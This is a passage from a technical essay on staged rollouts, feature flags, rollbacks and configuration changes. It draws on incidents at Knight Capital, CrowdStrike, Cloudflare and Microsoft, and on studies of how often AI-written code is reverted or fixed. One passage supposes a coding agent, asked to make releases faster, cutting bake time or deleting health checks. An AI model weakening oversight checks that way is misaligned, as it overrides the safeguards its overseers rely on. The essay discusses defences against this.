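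Running the tests once with every flag off and once with every flag on leaves half the pairwise combinations untested. Ten flags form 45 pairs with four settings each, or 180 combinations, and the two runs cover only the 90 in which both flags match. Unless someone writes a separate test, nothing checks the new checkout page with the old tax calculation, although some users will get that combination while the two features are at different stages of rollout. A fault that occurs only when two features are both on may also go unnoticed in production until the rollouts are further along. If each flag is independently on for 5% of users, only one user in 400 has both features.

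Teams could limit the number of combinations by removing flags promptly, but they often don't. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, counted the flags in two large open-source programs. Over five years, GitLab, a software development platform, added about 56 flags a month and removed about 49. By August 2025, it had 403. Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines, had 155. The median flag lasted 185 days in GitLab and 734 in Kubernetes, compared with the week or two that Hodgson suggests for a release flag. Some of the delay is deliberate, since Kubernetes schedules the removal of a flag several versions after its feature is finished. Tërnava also found signs that GitLab's total was levelling off.

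When a flag has been on for everyone for months, the old branch remains in the program as dead code. Uber warned that such code can start running again unexpectedly, for example because of an error in the flag management system. Engineers also have to keep testing it.

### Removing old flags

Uber built a tool called Piranha to delete the code that old feature flags leave behind. An engineer gives it the name of a flag and the branch to keep. Piranha analyses the structure of the program, removes the condition and the unused branch, and sends the change to the flag's author. According to InfoQ (2020), 99.41% of its changes to Objective-C code passed the automated tests, but only 71.46% of its changes to Java code did. Uber's engineers dealt with almost 95% of the Objective-C changes and about 55% of the Java ones.

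Language models now do some of the work of removing old feature flags. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a system that gives a model the flag's name, its final value and every file that uses it. The model deletes unused functions well but has difficulty with tests that involve several flags at once. People also find these tests hard, and the system leaves some of them for human reviewers.

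The most detailed results come from the delivery company DoorDash. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that the company has 56,000 flags and adds about 2,300 a month. DoorDash counts 1,659 flags as stale, and one criterion is that nobody has modified the flag for 90 days. Removing one by hand takes an estimated one to two hours. Piranha's approach did not suit DoorDash, because a flag's name, the function that looks it up and the condition that uses it are usually in different files.

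To remove a feature flag at DoorDash, one AI agent finds every use of the flag and looks up its current setting in production. An engineer confirms which code path to keep. A second agent then edits a separate copy of the code, runs the tests and proposes the change. The lookup is essential because the default in the code may be off while every user has the feature on. An agent that read only the code could remove a feature that everyone was using, and the team could not restore it by switching the flag, because the flag would be gone too.

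Of 50 flag removals, engineers accepted 31 as the agent first wrote them and 14 after minor revision. The other five needed substantial human work because the agent had missed part of a long chain of functions. The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79. At that price, removing 2,300 flags a month would cost about $11,000 in model fees, plus the engineers' time.

Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs from the 50 changes. This is encouraging, but a sample of 50 with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 6%, and they do not say how long they watched. Six of the changes failed DoorDash's automated checks because too few of the changed lines had tests. The agents had instructions to test at least 95% of those lines but sometimes miscalculated their coverage. The checks caught the shortfall because they measured coverage independently of the agents.

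### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it reused an old flag. The case predates coding agents, but it shows what can happen when old code runs again and a rollback brings back more of it. The account below follows the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

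Knight traded through a program called SMARS, which took a customer's order and sent one or more smaller orders to the stock exchanges until it had filled the original. One SMARS function, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. If anything had started Power Peg after that, it would have sent orders without end.

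In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag for it. An order with the flag set to "yes" would therefore start the new function on an updated server but start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

Knight deployed the new code in stages from 27 July, to a limited number of servers on successive days. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The staged rollout did not reveal the mistake, probably because no orders with the flag set would arrive until the programme opened.

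At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Senior staff soon saw large holdings building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the trading, so SMARS kept sending orders while engineers looked for the fault.

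In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and orders with the flag set to "yes" kept arriving, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The rollback had restored a program that was harmless only as long as nobody used that flag. Stopping the flag or disconnecting SMARS from the market would probably have ended the trading, whichever version each server had.

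In about 45 minutes, the 212 customer orders that reached Power Peg produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold another $3.15 billion of stock it did not own. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

Preventing the incident would have been easier than reversing 4 million trades. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the deploy could have prevented it. Knight could also have acted on the emails, or found the broken counting in 2005 by retesting Power Peg.

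### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback cannot recall a message or a payment, so the team has to send a correction, and paddo advises teams to write the code for corrections in advance.

Wrong records also stay in the database after a rollback. Suppose a company creates 50,000 invoices an hour, a canary handles 10% of them, and the new version gets 2% of its totals wrong. After an hour, there are 100 bad invoices. Rolling back prevents more, but someone still has to find those 100, which is much easier if the company recorded which version created each invoice. Restoring a backup from before the deploy would remove the bad invoices along with almost 50,000 good ones.

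Rolling back a canary leaves the data it wrote in place. If the old version cannot read those records, as happened at CloudKitchens, it keeps failing on them until someone converts them.

A company cannot withdraw an app from its customers' phones. It can publish a newer version, but people may take weeks to install it. Teams usually protect against this by shipping risky features switched off and turning them on later with a flag, but that does not help if the app crashes before it can fetch the flag's setting. As paddo points out, copies of web pages on servers close to users can also keep showing an error after the company has corrected the original, so the team has to clear those copies separately.

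### Changing a database in reversible steps

Changes to a database's structure, or schema, need particular care because the old and new versions of a program usually share one database. Suppose a shop stores order totals in dollars, in a column called "total", and wants to switch to cents. If it converts the column and deploys a new program at the same time, an order for $19.99 becomes 1999. After a rollback, the old program reads this as $1,999.

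The expand-then-contract method avoids this by adding the new column first, moving the program over to it gradually, and removing the old column last:

| Step | Change | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty column, "total_cents" | Remove it, since nothing uses it yet |
| 2 | Deploy a version that writes both columns but reads "total" | Redeploy the old version, for which "total" is still correct |
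| 3 | Fill in "total_cents" for older orders and compare the columns | Correct the conversion and fill it in again |
| 4 | Turn on a flag so that the program reads "total_cents" | Turn off the flag |
| 5 | Deploy a version that writes only "total_cents" | Fill in "total" for orders placed since, and return to the version from step 2 |
| 6 | Remove "total" | None, except restoring a backup |

Suppose the version in step 2 calculates cents by multiplying by 100 and discarding any fraction. Most programming languages store 19.99 as a slightly smaller number, so the result is 1998 and the shop loses a cent. The program reports no error and runs no slower, so the usual health checks pass. The comparison in step 3 exposes the mistake, and the team can work out the correct figure from the old column, which still contains 19.99. If the shop had already removed that column, it would need a backup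 or the customer's receipt.

Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 each need a deploy, so at four or five business days per change, as in the AWS schedule, the whole sequence takes 16 to 20 business days. As paddo advises, both the old and the new should keep working long enough for the team to change its mind. An AI agent can write all six steps in a few minutes, but customers will still need just as long to place enough orders to reveal a fault in step 4.

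### Why old changes are harder to undo

The day after a merge, a team can often return to the previous version and lose very little. After two weeks, at the OpenAI team's pace of about ten merges a day, redeploying the version from before a faulty merge would also remove about 140 other changes.

The team could instead revert only the faulty change, by merging a new change that undoes it. This works if nothing else depends on the faulty change. Suppose a change makes the function that estimates delivery dates return a range of days instead of a single day. A later change puts the range in customers' emails, and another saves it in the database. If the team restores the old function, those two later changes no longer work. A test may catch this, or the shop may send emails with a blank where the date should be. Customers' own programs may also expect a range.

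Once other changes have been built on a faulty one, writing a new fix may be the only practical option, even though it is the slowest. The more changes a team merges each day, the sooner the faulty code has others depending on it. Microsoft's faulty server fix of July 2026 was over three months old when it caused an outage.

A flag keeps the old branch available, but engineers usually add new work to the branch that people use, so the old one gradually stops fitting the rest of the program, as Power Peg did. GitHub generally avoids this by removing a flag a few days or weeks after everyone has the feature, but a fault that appears later takes longer to remedy. A team that keeps its flags longer has to keep testing the old branches so that it can switch back safely.

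### Whether a flag makes an agent-written change safe

Companies that sell feature-flag services recommend them for vibe coding, in which people let an AI write software and read little of the code. ConfigCat says, "If something goes wrong, you flip the flag off." This is mostly right for a new page or button that stores no data.

Turning off a feature flag undoes a change only if the flag controls all of it. *Feature Flag*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, advises developers to put flags only at the points where users enter a new feature, because a flag around every piece of code would be hard to maintain. This works when all the new code is reached only through those points. But suppose an agent builds a new checkout page behind a flag and, to make it work, also edits the tax function that the old page uses. Turning the flag off removes the new page but leaves the edited tax function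 running for everyone. The same can happen when the agent updates a shared library or changes the database.

A team can test whether the flag covers the whole change by deploying the new version to a canary with the flag off. If it does, users should see no change, and the canary's measurements should match the control's apart from chance. A clear difference suggests that part of the change is outside the flag. The test catches only effects that show up in the measurements, so it would probably miss a tax function that was wrong by one cent.

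The old path also has to work when the team needs it. GitHub's test run with all flags off helps, but it does not cover everything users have done since the rollout began. Suppose some customers used the new checkout to split an order between two addresses. If the old program has no place for a second address, turning off the flag may leave those orders incomplete. The team needs a test that turns the flag on, creates some orders, turns the flag off and opens those orders again.

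The flag may also be part of the code that nobody has read. An agent that misunderstands a change can also put the flag around it incorrectly. It might reverse the condition, so that "off" shows the new feature, or read the setting only when the program starts, so that switching it off does nothing until every machine restarts. If it does not pass along the user's ID, people will move between the two versions at random. Some of these mistakes are easy to miss while everything else is working. Even a purpose-built kill switch can fail when someone finally uses it, as happened at Cloudflare.

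DoorDash's results are some evidence that agents can handle flags, but those agents were removing flags whose correct value an engineer had already confirmed. The results do not show how well agents place new flags, which requires judging everything a change might affect. A simple precaution is an automated test that turns each new flag on and off again in a running program and checks the behaviour both times.

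A reviewer who has no time to read 670 new lines can still find the flag's condition and check which existing files the agent edited outside it. Those edits need closer reading and their own rollback plan, because turning off the flag will not undo them.

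## Changes that skip the stages

A staged rollout can catch faults only in changes that go through it. Companies that release code in stages often send settings and data files to every machine at once, and their engineers may use the quickest release route in an emergency. A fault in the release system can also make it ignore the stages. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Microsoft have all had large outages after changes skipped the stages in one of these ways. None of the three attributed these outages to a coding agent, but agents can edit many of the same kinds of files.

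### Configuration and data files

A program's configuration is the settings and data it reads while it runs, such as a size limit or a list of blocked addresses. A new value can change what the program does as much as new code can. But changing a value doesn't require building a new version of the program, so configuration often reaches production by a separate, faster route.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. It released the program, called the sensor, in stages: first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company sent descriptions of new attacks separately, as data files that went straight to customers' machines after an automated check.

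One type of file used by CrowdStrike's Windows sensor had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every file allowed any value in the last field. On 19 July 2024, a new file required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed on millions of devices (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

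The staged release of the sensor had not exposed the mismatch, because no data file then in use triggered it. Staging the data file probably would have exposed it, since machines crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor the kind of notification the file covered. CrowdStrike now sends new files to a canary first and then to wider groups, with bake time in between.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

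Cloudflare passes visitors' requests on to its customers' websites and filters out attacks. When its network fails, visitors get an error page instead of the site. One of its filters scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The scoring model depends on a file that lists the traits it uses. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

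Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions. At 11:05 UTC, engineers were gradually letting users of a database see some underlying tables that had been hidden from them. The query that generates the file looked up a table's columns by table name without specifying the database. Under the new permissions, it also matched the underlying copy of the table and returned columns more than once. The file grew from its usual 60 or so entries to more than 200.

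Cloudflare's traffic-handling program set aside memory for 200 entries. The newer version stopped with an error when it read a longer file. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors.

The permissions change was rolled out in stages, so at first only part of the database had it. This did not limit the damage, because any part of the database could generate the file for the whole network. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good one if it ran on an old part, so websites failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down as well.

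An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Prince's timeline. The engineers did not focus on restoring an old file until 13:37, and most traffic recovered at 14:30. The main outage lasted about three hours, although Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published a month later, puts it at two hours and ten minutes. The engineers spent most of that time finding the cause.

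Staging the file would have limited the damage and made the cause easier to find. If each new file had gone to 1% of machines first, and only those had failed, the engineers would have known within minutes to suspect the file. Even a file that changes every five minutes can go through a short canary. One minute on 1% of machines and two minutes on 10% would have been enough to expose a fault this severe, and would have delayed each file's full rollout by three minutes.

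A configuration change that spreads in seconds can also take hours to reverse. Three weeks earlier, an accidental configuration change had disrupted Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs traffic to many websites. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to the university's users, records almost nine hours of disruption. Microsoft reloaded the configuration gradually across many machines, because reloading them all at once could have overloaded the services that depended on them.

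### A kill switch in an emergency

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed security hole in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Its firewall could hold 128 KB of each request in memory for inspection, and engineers began a gradual rollout that raised the limit to 1 MB. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off.

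Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch that sends its setting through a global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). They had used the switch before and followed the written procedure, but this was the first time anyone had used it on a rule that runs a second set of rules and then collects their results. The program correctly skipped the second set, but then tried to collect results that did not exist.

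The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected only customers on the older version of the traffic-handling program who used a particular set of firewall rules, but those customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Almost every request to their sites failed from 08:47 until 09:12, when engineers finished reversing the change.

The urgent security change had gone through the stages, but the outage came from a secondary step that The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls seemingly innocent. This is a problem for any policy that lets engineers skip the stages for harmless changes, because they have to decide which changes are harmless before they have any measurements. Cloudflare was already reviewing the global configuration system after the November outage but had not finished the new safeguards.

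Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly favours kill switches, because every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and engineers then need controls they can change immediately. That is a good reason to keep a fast route for a service that is already failing, but not for the testing tool, which was harming nobody and could have stayed on for another ten minutes. A better default would be to stage kill switches too, and let an engineer override the stages when users are already suffering.

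The stages could be very short. Cloudflare's change caused errors on 28% of its traffic for 25 minutes, which is equivalent to losing all of its traffic for seven minutes. Automatic alerts went off three minutes after the change. If the change had gone to 1% of servers first, and those alerts had triggered an immediate rollback, the loss would have been equivalent to losing all traffic for about half a second.

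### How long a security fix should wait

While a security fix goes through a staged rollout, attackers can still exploit the hole on machines that do not have the fix yet. In November 2026, after the faulty server fix from July had brought down Microsoft 365, Reuters reported on internal memos about how Microsoft wanted to change its engineering. According to Business Today's summary of the Reuters report, Microsoft wants urgent security fixes to be safely deployed worldwide within an hour of detection. An earlier fix took five to six days to reach the whole world.

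AWS's usual minimum for the first one-machine stage would use up that hour. Microsoft's hour also has to include diagnosing the hole, writing the fix and testing it. If that takes 30 minutes, it leaves time for three ten-minute stages. On a busy service, ten minutes is long enough to detect a crash but too short to detect a fault that affects only people in countries where it is the middle of the night.

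How long to wait depends mostly on how fast attackers are doing damage. Suppose one urgent fix in 50 is faulty, and a faulty fix that reaches everyone costs $5 million. Releasing each fix to everyone immediately then costs an average of $100,000 per fix. A canary reduces that average by catching some of the faulty fixes, but attackers continue to do damage while it runs. The table assumes that the canary is too small to do much harm itself, and that each extra hour of watching catches fewer faults than the one before.

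| Bake time before worldwide release | Faulty fixes that still get through | Average cost if attackers do $50,000 of damage an hour | Average cost if they do $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 15 minutes | 40% | $52,500 | $40,125 |
| 1 hour | 30% | $80,000 | $30,500 |
| 12 hours | 20% | $620,000 | $26,000 |
| 5 days | 10% | $6,010,000 | $70,000 |

With these numbers, the best wait is 15 minutes during a serious attack and 12 hours when few attackers are using the hole. Five days is too long in either case, and releasing at once is not the cheapest choice in either, because the canary catches the most faults in its first few minutes. Releasing at once would be cheapest if attackers were doing more than $240,000 of damage an hour, since 15 minutes of that would cost more than the $60,000 the canary saves. Microsoft's aim looks reasonable for a hole that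 attackers are already using, as long as the hour includes some bake time. A team that applied it to every security fix would give up useful checks for little benefit.

A company can also block the attack by other means while the fix goes through its stages, which can allow a longer bake time. Cloudflare, which sells this kind of protection, argues that the defences around a security hole matter more than how quickly a company fixes it. But a blocking rule is another urgent change to production, and Cloudflare's December outage began with an attempt to strengthen such a defence.

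### When the release system is faulty

Azure Active Directory (Azure AD) was the sign-in service for Microsoft 365 and many other companies' programs. In 2020, its updates normally went first to test machines with no customer data, then to Microsoft's own staff, and then to customers. An update took several days to pass through all five groups, which Microsoft calls rings.

On 28 September 2020, engineers released an update intended for the test machines. It contained a fault that made Azure AD crash on startup, the easiest kind for a first stage to catch. But the release system had a bug in the part that read where each update should go, so it sent the update to all five rings at once.

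Microsoft's own analysis, reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020), gives the following timeline:

- 21:25 UTC: the update reached production. Monitoring detected the failure within five minutes.
- 22:02: engineers had found the cause and started an automatic rollback. It failed, because the bug had also corrupted the records that the rollback needed.
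- 22:47: engineers began restoring the old settings by hand, without the release system. This took more than an hour.
- 00:23: most of the service was back to normal. Some sign-ins continued to fail until 02:25.

For most of the outage, only 17% of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded, compared with 81% in Europe. ZDNET reported that many locked-out customers could not read Microsoft's updates about the outage, because they had to sign in to see them.

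The staged rollout and the automatic rollback relied on the same records, so they were not independent protections. Suppose the stages fail in one release out of 1,000 and rollback fails one time in 100. Both would fail together in one release out of 100,000 if the failures were independent, but in as many as one in 1,000 if a single bug caused both. A team that counts on rollback to make up for a missed canary therefore needs to check what the two have in common.

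Microsoft fixed the bug and changed the rollback system so it could restore an earlier copy of the records. The company also began practising rollbacks more often and on a larger scale.

### Staging configuration like code

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, using a process that *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) calls Health Mediated Deployments. A new version goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. In December 2025, Cloudflare promised to put configuration through the same process by the end of March 2026.

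The work itself caused another outage before it was finished. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks so that traffic can reach the customers' sites. Staff had been removing these addresses by hand when customers asked, and Cloudflare wanted a safer, automatic process. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the new task queried a database for the addresses awaiting deletion but left the value of that filter blank. The database's software ignored the blank filter and returned every address, and the task began deleting them all.

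In 50 minutes, the task withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought. Tuber and Trumic point out that some customers were unaffected because the task worked through the list gradually. A staged rollout would also have checked the results after the first few deletions, but this task had no such check and ran until an engineer found and stopped it. The code had passed a review and gone through a normal deploy, and the damage came from what it did to live data afterward.

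Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the planned work was complete. The main component of that work is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change and releases it in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. A package can contain a data file like the one that failed in November or a switch like the one that failed in December. Cloudflare says internal configuration changes now go out gradually "in most cases", but doesn't list the exceptions.

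Some of Cloudflare's other changes help even when a bad file gets past the stages. If a program cannot read a new file, it should now keep using the last one that worked. If it has no such file, it either lets traffic through with fewer checks or blocks it, depending on which would do less harm. Cloudflare also set up backup access to 18 important internal services and practised using it with more than 200 staff, because its security systems had slowed engineers down during both 2025 outages.

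Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, which is plausible because the fault was severe and immediate. The company also checks code before the merge. An AI reviewer compares every change against written rules and asks for an extra human review when a change may break one. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both 2025 outages before the merge, but this is easier to claim now that it has learned from the outages which rules to write.

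### Agents that edit settings, prompts and pipelines

A coding agent may find settings, prompts and release instructions in the same repository as the program. Suppose a team asks an agent to stop a service from timing out, and the agent raises a limit in a configuration file. A reviewer can read that one line in seconds, but if the file goes to every machine at once, a mistake in it would reach more machines than a mistake in a 670-line code change that starts on a canary. Reviewers therefore need to know how each file reaches production as well as what changed in it.

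Changes to prompts also need a staged rollout. A prompt is the set of written instructions that a product built on a language model sends to the model with each user's request. Suppose an agent shortens the prompt of a customer-service assistant and drops the sentence that limits refunds to 30 days. The program still runs without errors, but the assistant may begin approving refunds it should refuse. The company could give the new prompt to 5% of customers and compare their refunds with those of a control group that still has the old one. But if the prompt is in a settings file that updates everywhere within seconds, all customers get the new version at once and there is no control group.

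Changes to the pipeline's instructions are harder to test. Suppose a team asks an agent to make releases faster, and the agent cuts the bake time from an hour to five minutes or removes a health check that often fails. A canary will show nothing wrong, because the service has not changed. The harm comes weeks later, when a faulty release gets through. A person should therefore approve any change to the stages, the health checks or the rollback process. The team can also release a deliberately broken version afterwards, as Davidovich and Chamley suggest for testing a canary, to check that the pipeline still stops it.

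Telling an agent always to use the staged route is a weak safeguard, because the agent may misunderstand which changes the instruction covers. Having the configuration system refuse any change that has not passed its stages is safer. The agent's account can have permission to propose changes but not to use the emergency route, which a person would have to open. This adds little delay in a real emergency, when engineers are already working on the problem.

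An agent with direct access to production can also do damage without changing any file. If it runs a command that deletes customer records, the pipeline has no merge or deploy to check. Cloudflare plans to guard against this kind of fault by automatically stopping any process that withdraws addresses too quickly or too widely. In the February outage, a 1% limit would have stopped the task after 43 blocks of addresses, or about two minutes at its average speed.

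## How often AI-written changes fail in production

Researchers can rarely trace an outage to an agent-written change, so most study what developers do with the code after the merge. In results published so far, developers revert AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones. They may fix bugs in AI-written changes more often, but that finding depends partly on how researchers count bug fixes.

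### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review and merging) a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

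Reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests that anyone reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Even so, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. It should have risen if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that nothing else would have caught.

This is the best evidence so far that a company can reduce human review without an obvious drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about canaries, because He and colleagues did not measure what the company's tests, AI reviewers or release system caught. Any of them could have kept the revert rate down.

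The study also counts pull requests that revert earlier changes, but it doesn't identify which change each one reverted. AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this doesn't show how often AI-written code was itself reverted. Because the company's total volume roughly tripled, there would be about three times as many reverts even if their share stayed the same.

He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could have repaired old faults or new ones. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been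 busier in general, not just with repairs. The test is coarse because it misses fixes by colleagues and counts fixes to unrelated files.

### Reverts in other studies

Three other comparisons cover far more code. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), Tran, Lewis and colleagues, all at Google, studied 3.52 million changes at a large technology company they do not name. The company's tools record which characters came from AI as developers work, so the researchers did not have to guess which code AI wrote.

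Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects over 13 months. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a census of public code, gives separate results for different agents.

| Source | AI-written code | Reverts relative to human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | C++ at one company | About 0.9 times as many |
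| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) | Commits by Claude Code | 0.68 times (1.1% against 1.6%) |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits by Aider | 0.18 times |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits by OpenHands | 1.34 times |
| Xia and Miller | Lines in 182 projects | 1.42 times, with a margin of error from 0.57 to 3.54 |

The agents differ from one another more than AI-written and human-written code differ at the company Tran and colleagues studied. Part of the gap between Aider and OpenHands may come from differences in their users and projects. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in reverts, but their margin of error is so wide that agent-written lines could be anywhere from 43% less likely to three and a half times as likely to be reverted.

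The better a company's canaries and feature flags are, the more of its failures a count of reverts may miss. When a canary fails, the release system may restore the old version without anyone merging a revert, and the author then fixes the fault in a new change. Turning off a feature flag doesn't create a revert either.

### Bug fixes after the merge

A fix is more common than a revert and therefore easier to compare. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes to pull requests that popular open-source projects merged in the first half of 2025. They did it in three steps:

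1. For each merged pull request, they searched for later bug fixes that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days.
2. Two people read a sample of these pairs and judged whether the later change really repaired something the earlier one had introduced.
3. A language model judged the remaining pairs. When one of the researchers checked a new sample, 90% of the fixes the model had identified were real.

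The search alone would have greatly overstated how many agent-written pull requests were later fixed. It found a possible fix for 22.9% of them, but the judges confirmed one for only 4.5%. Most of the other possible fixes had only changed the same file as the pull request.

In months with data on both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 3.68% of the 2,012 agent-written ones needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of the 4,063 human-written ones. That is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. The margin is wide because only 74 agent-written and 95 human-written changes had confirmed fixes.

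Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. This is mildly encouraging for staged rollouts, since a rollout at AWS takes most of a week. But many of these projects are libraries and tools that other people install, and they have no production service. Developers may have found the faults by reading the code or running tests, and nobody knows how many of the faults would have shown up in a canary's measurements.

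Xia and Miller reached a similar result by tracking individual lines of code. Later changes replaced or deleted agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones, but a larger share of the changes to agent-written lines were bug fixes. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agent-written lines and 2.7% of the human-written ones. Overall, agent-written lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate.

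In projects that merged more changes without review, agent-written lines were later changed more often relative to human-written lines. This relative rate rose by about 6% for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. This is only weak evidence against dropping review, because the result barely reaches statistical significance, the measure includes all later changes and not just corrections, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too.

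Agents make some of the fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote a faulty change also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes. Xia and Miller, however, found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. Corrections may take little effort when an agent writes them, as Lopopolo argues, but someone or something still has to notice the fault.

### How the method changes the result

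Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such findings depend on researchers' choices. They compared how long agent-written and human-written lines lasted before someone changed them, using 854,139 lines from 215 open-source projects. They then repeated the comparison in 88 ways.

The failure rate depends on whether researchers count lines or changes. Suppose an agent merges ten small changes that all last for years and one change of 5,000 lines that somebody deletes the next day. Most of the agent's lines failed, but ten of its eleven changes succeeded. If one commit deletes those 5,000 lines, a researcher who counts them as 5,000 independent failures will also be far too confident in the result.

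The results for Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, depended heavily on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, they found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human-written code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, they found this in only three, no more than chance would produce. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, usually lasted longer than human-written code with either method.

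They also reran five published studies' methods on their own data, and each result changed after a single change of method. Xia and Miller's finding about corrections depended on how they decided whether a later change was a bug fix. They used rules based on file types and commit messages, and a language model for unclear cases. One of them also labelled 100 commits by hand, and the two sets of labels matched closely. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, however, simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

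The higher rate of bug fixes is therefore plausible but not firmly established. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have the more convincing evidence for it, because they checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change. But their data are the oldest, ending in July 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which reviewers regarded as a large step forward for coding agents.

### What developers report

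In June and July 2025, DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 people who build and release software (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*). Respondents who used more AI tended to report higher throughput, meaning their teams delivered more changes and delivered them faster. They also tended to report more instability, DORA's term for releases that fail or need unplanned repairs.

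In the 2024 DORA survey, AI use was associated with lower throughput. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that a year later it was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

His explanation also shows why the survey cannot establish that using AI causes releases to fail. A team under pressure to ship quickly may use more AI and also test less, so its releases would fail more often even if the AI wrote perfect code. The answers are also people's own estimates about whole teams, so they cannot show whether the failed releases contained AI-written changes.

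### Figures from companies that sell tools

The worst figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. According to Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, Faros found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and bugs per pull request by 28.7% as teams moved from low to high AI use.

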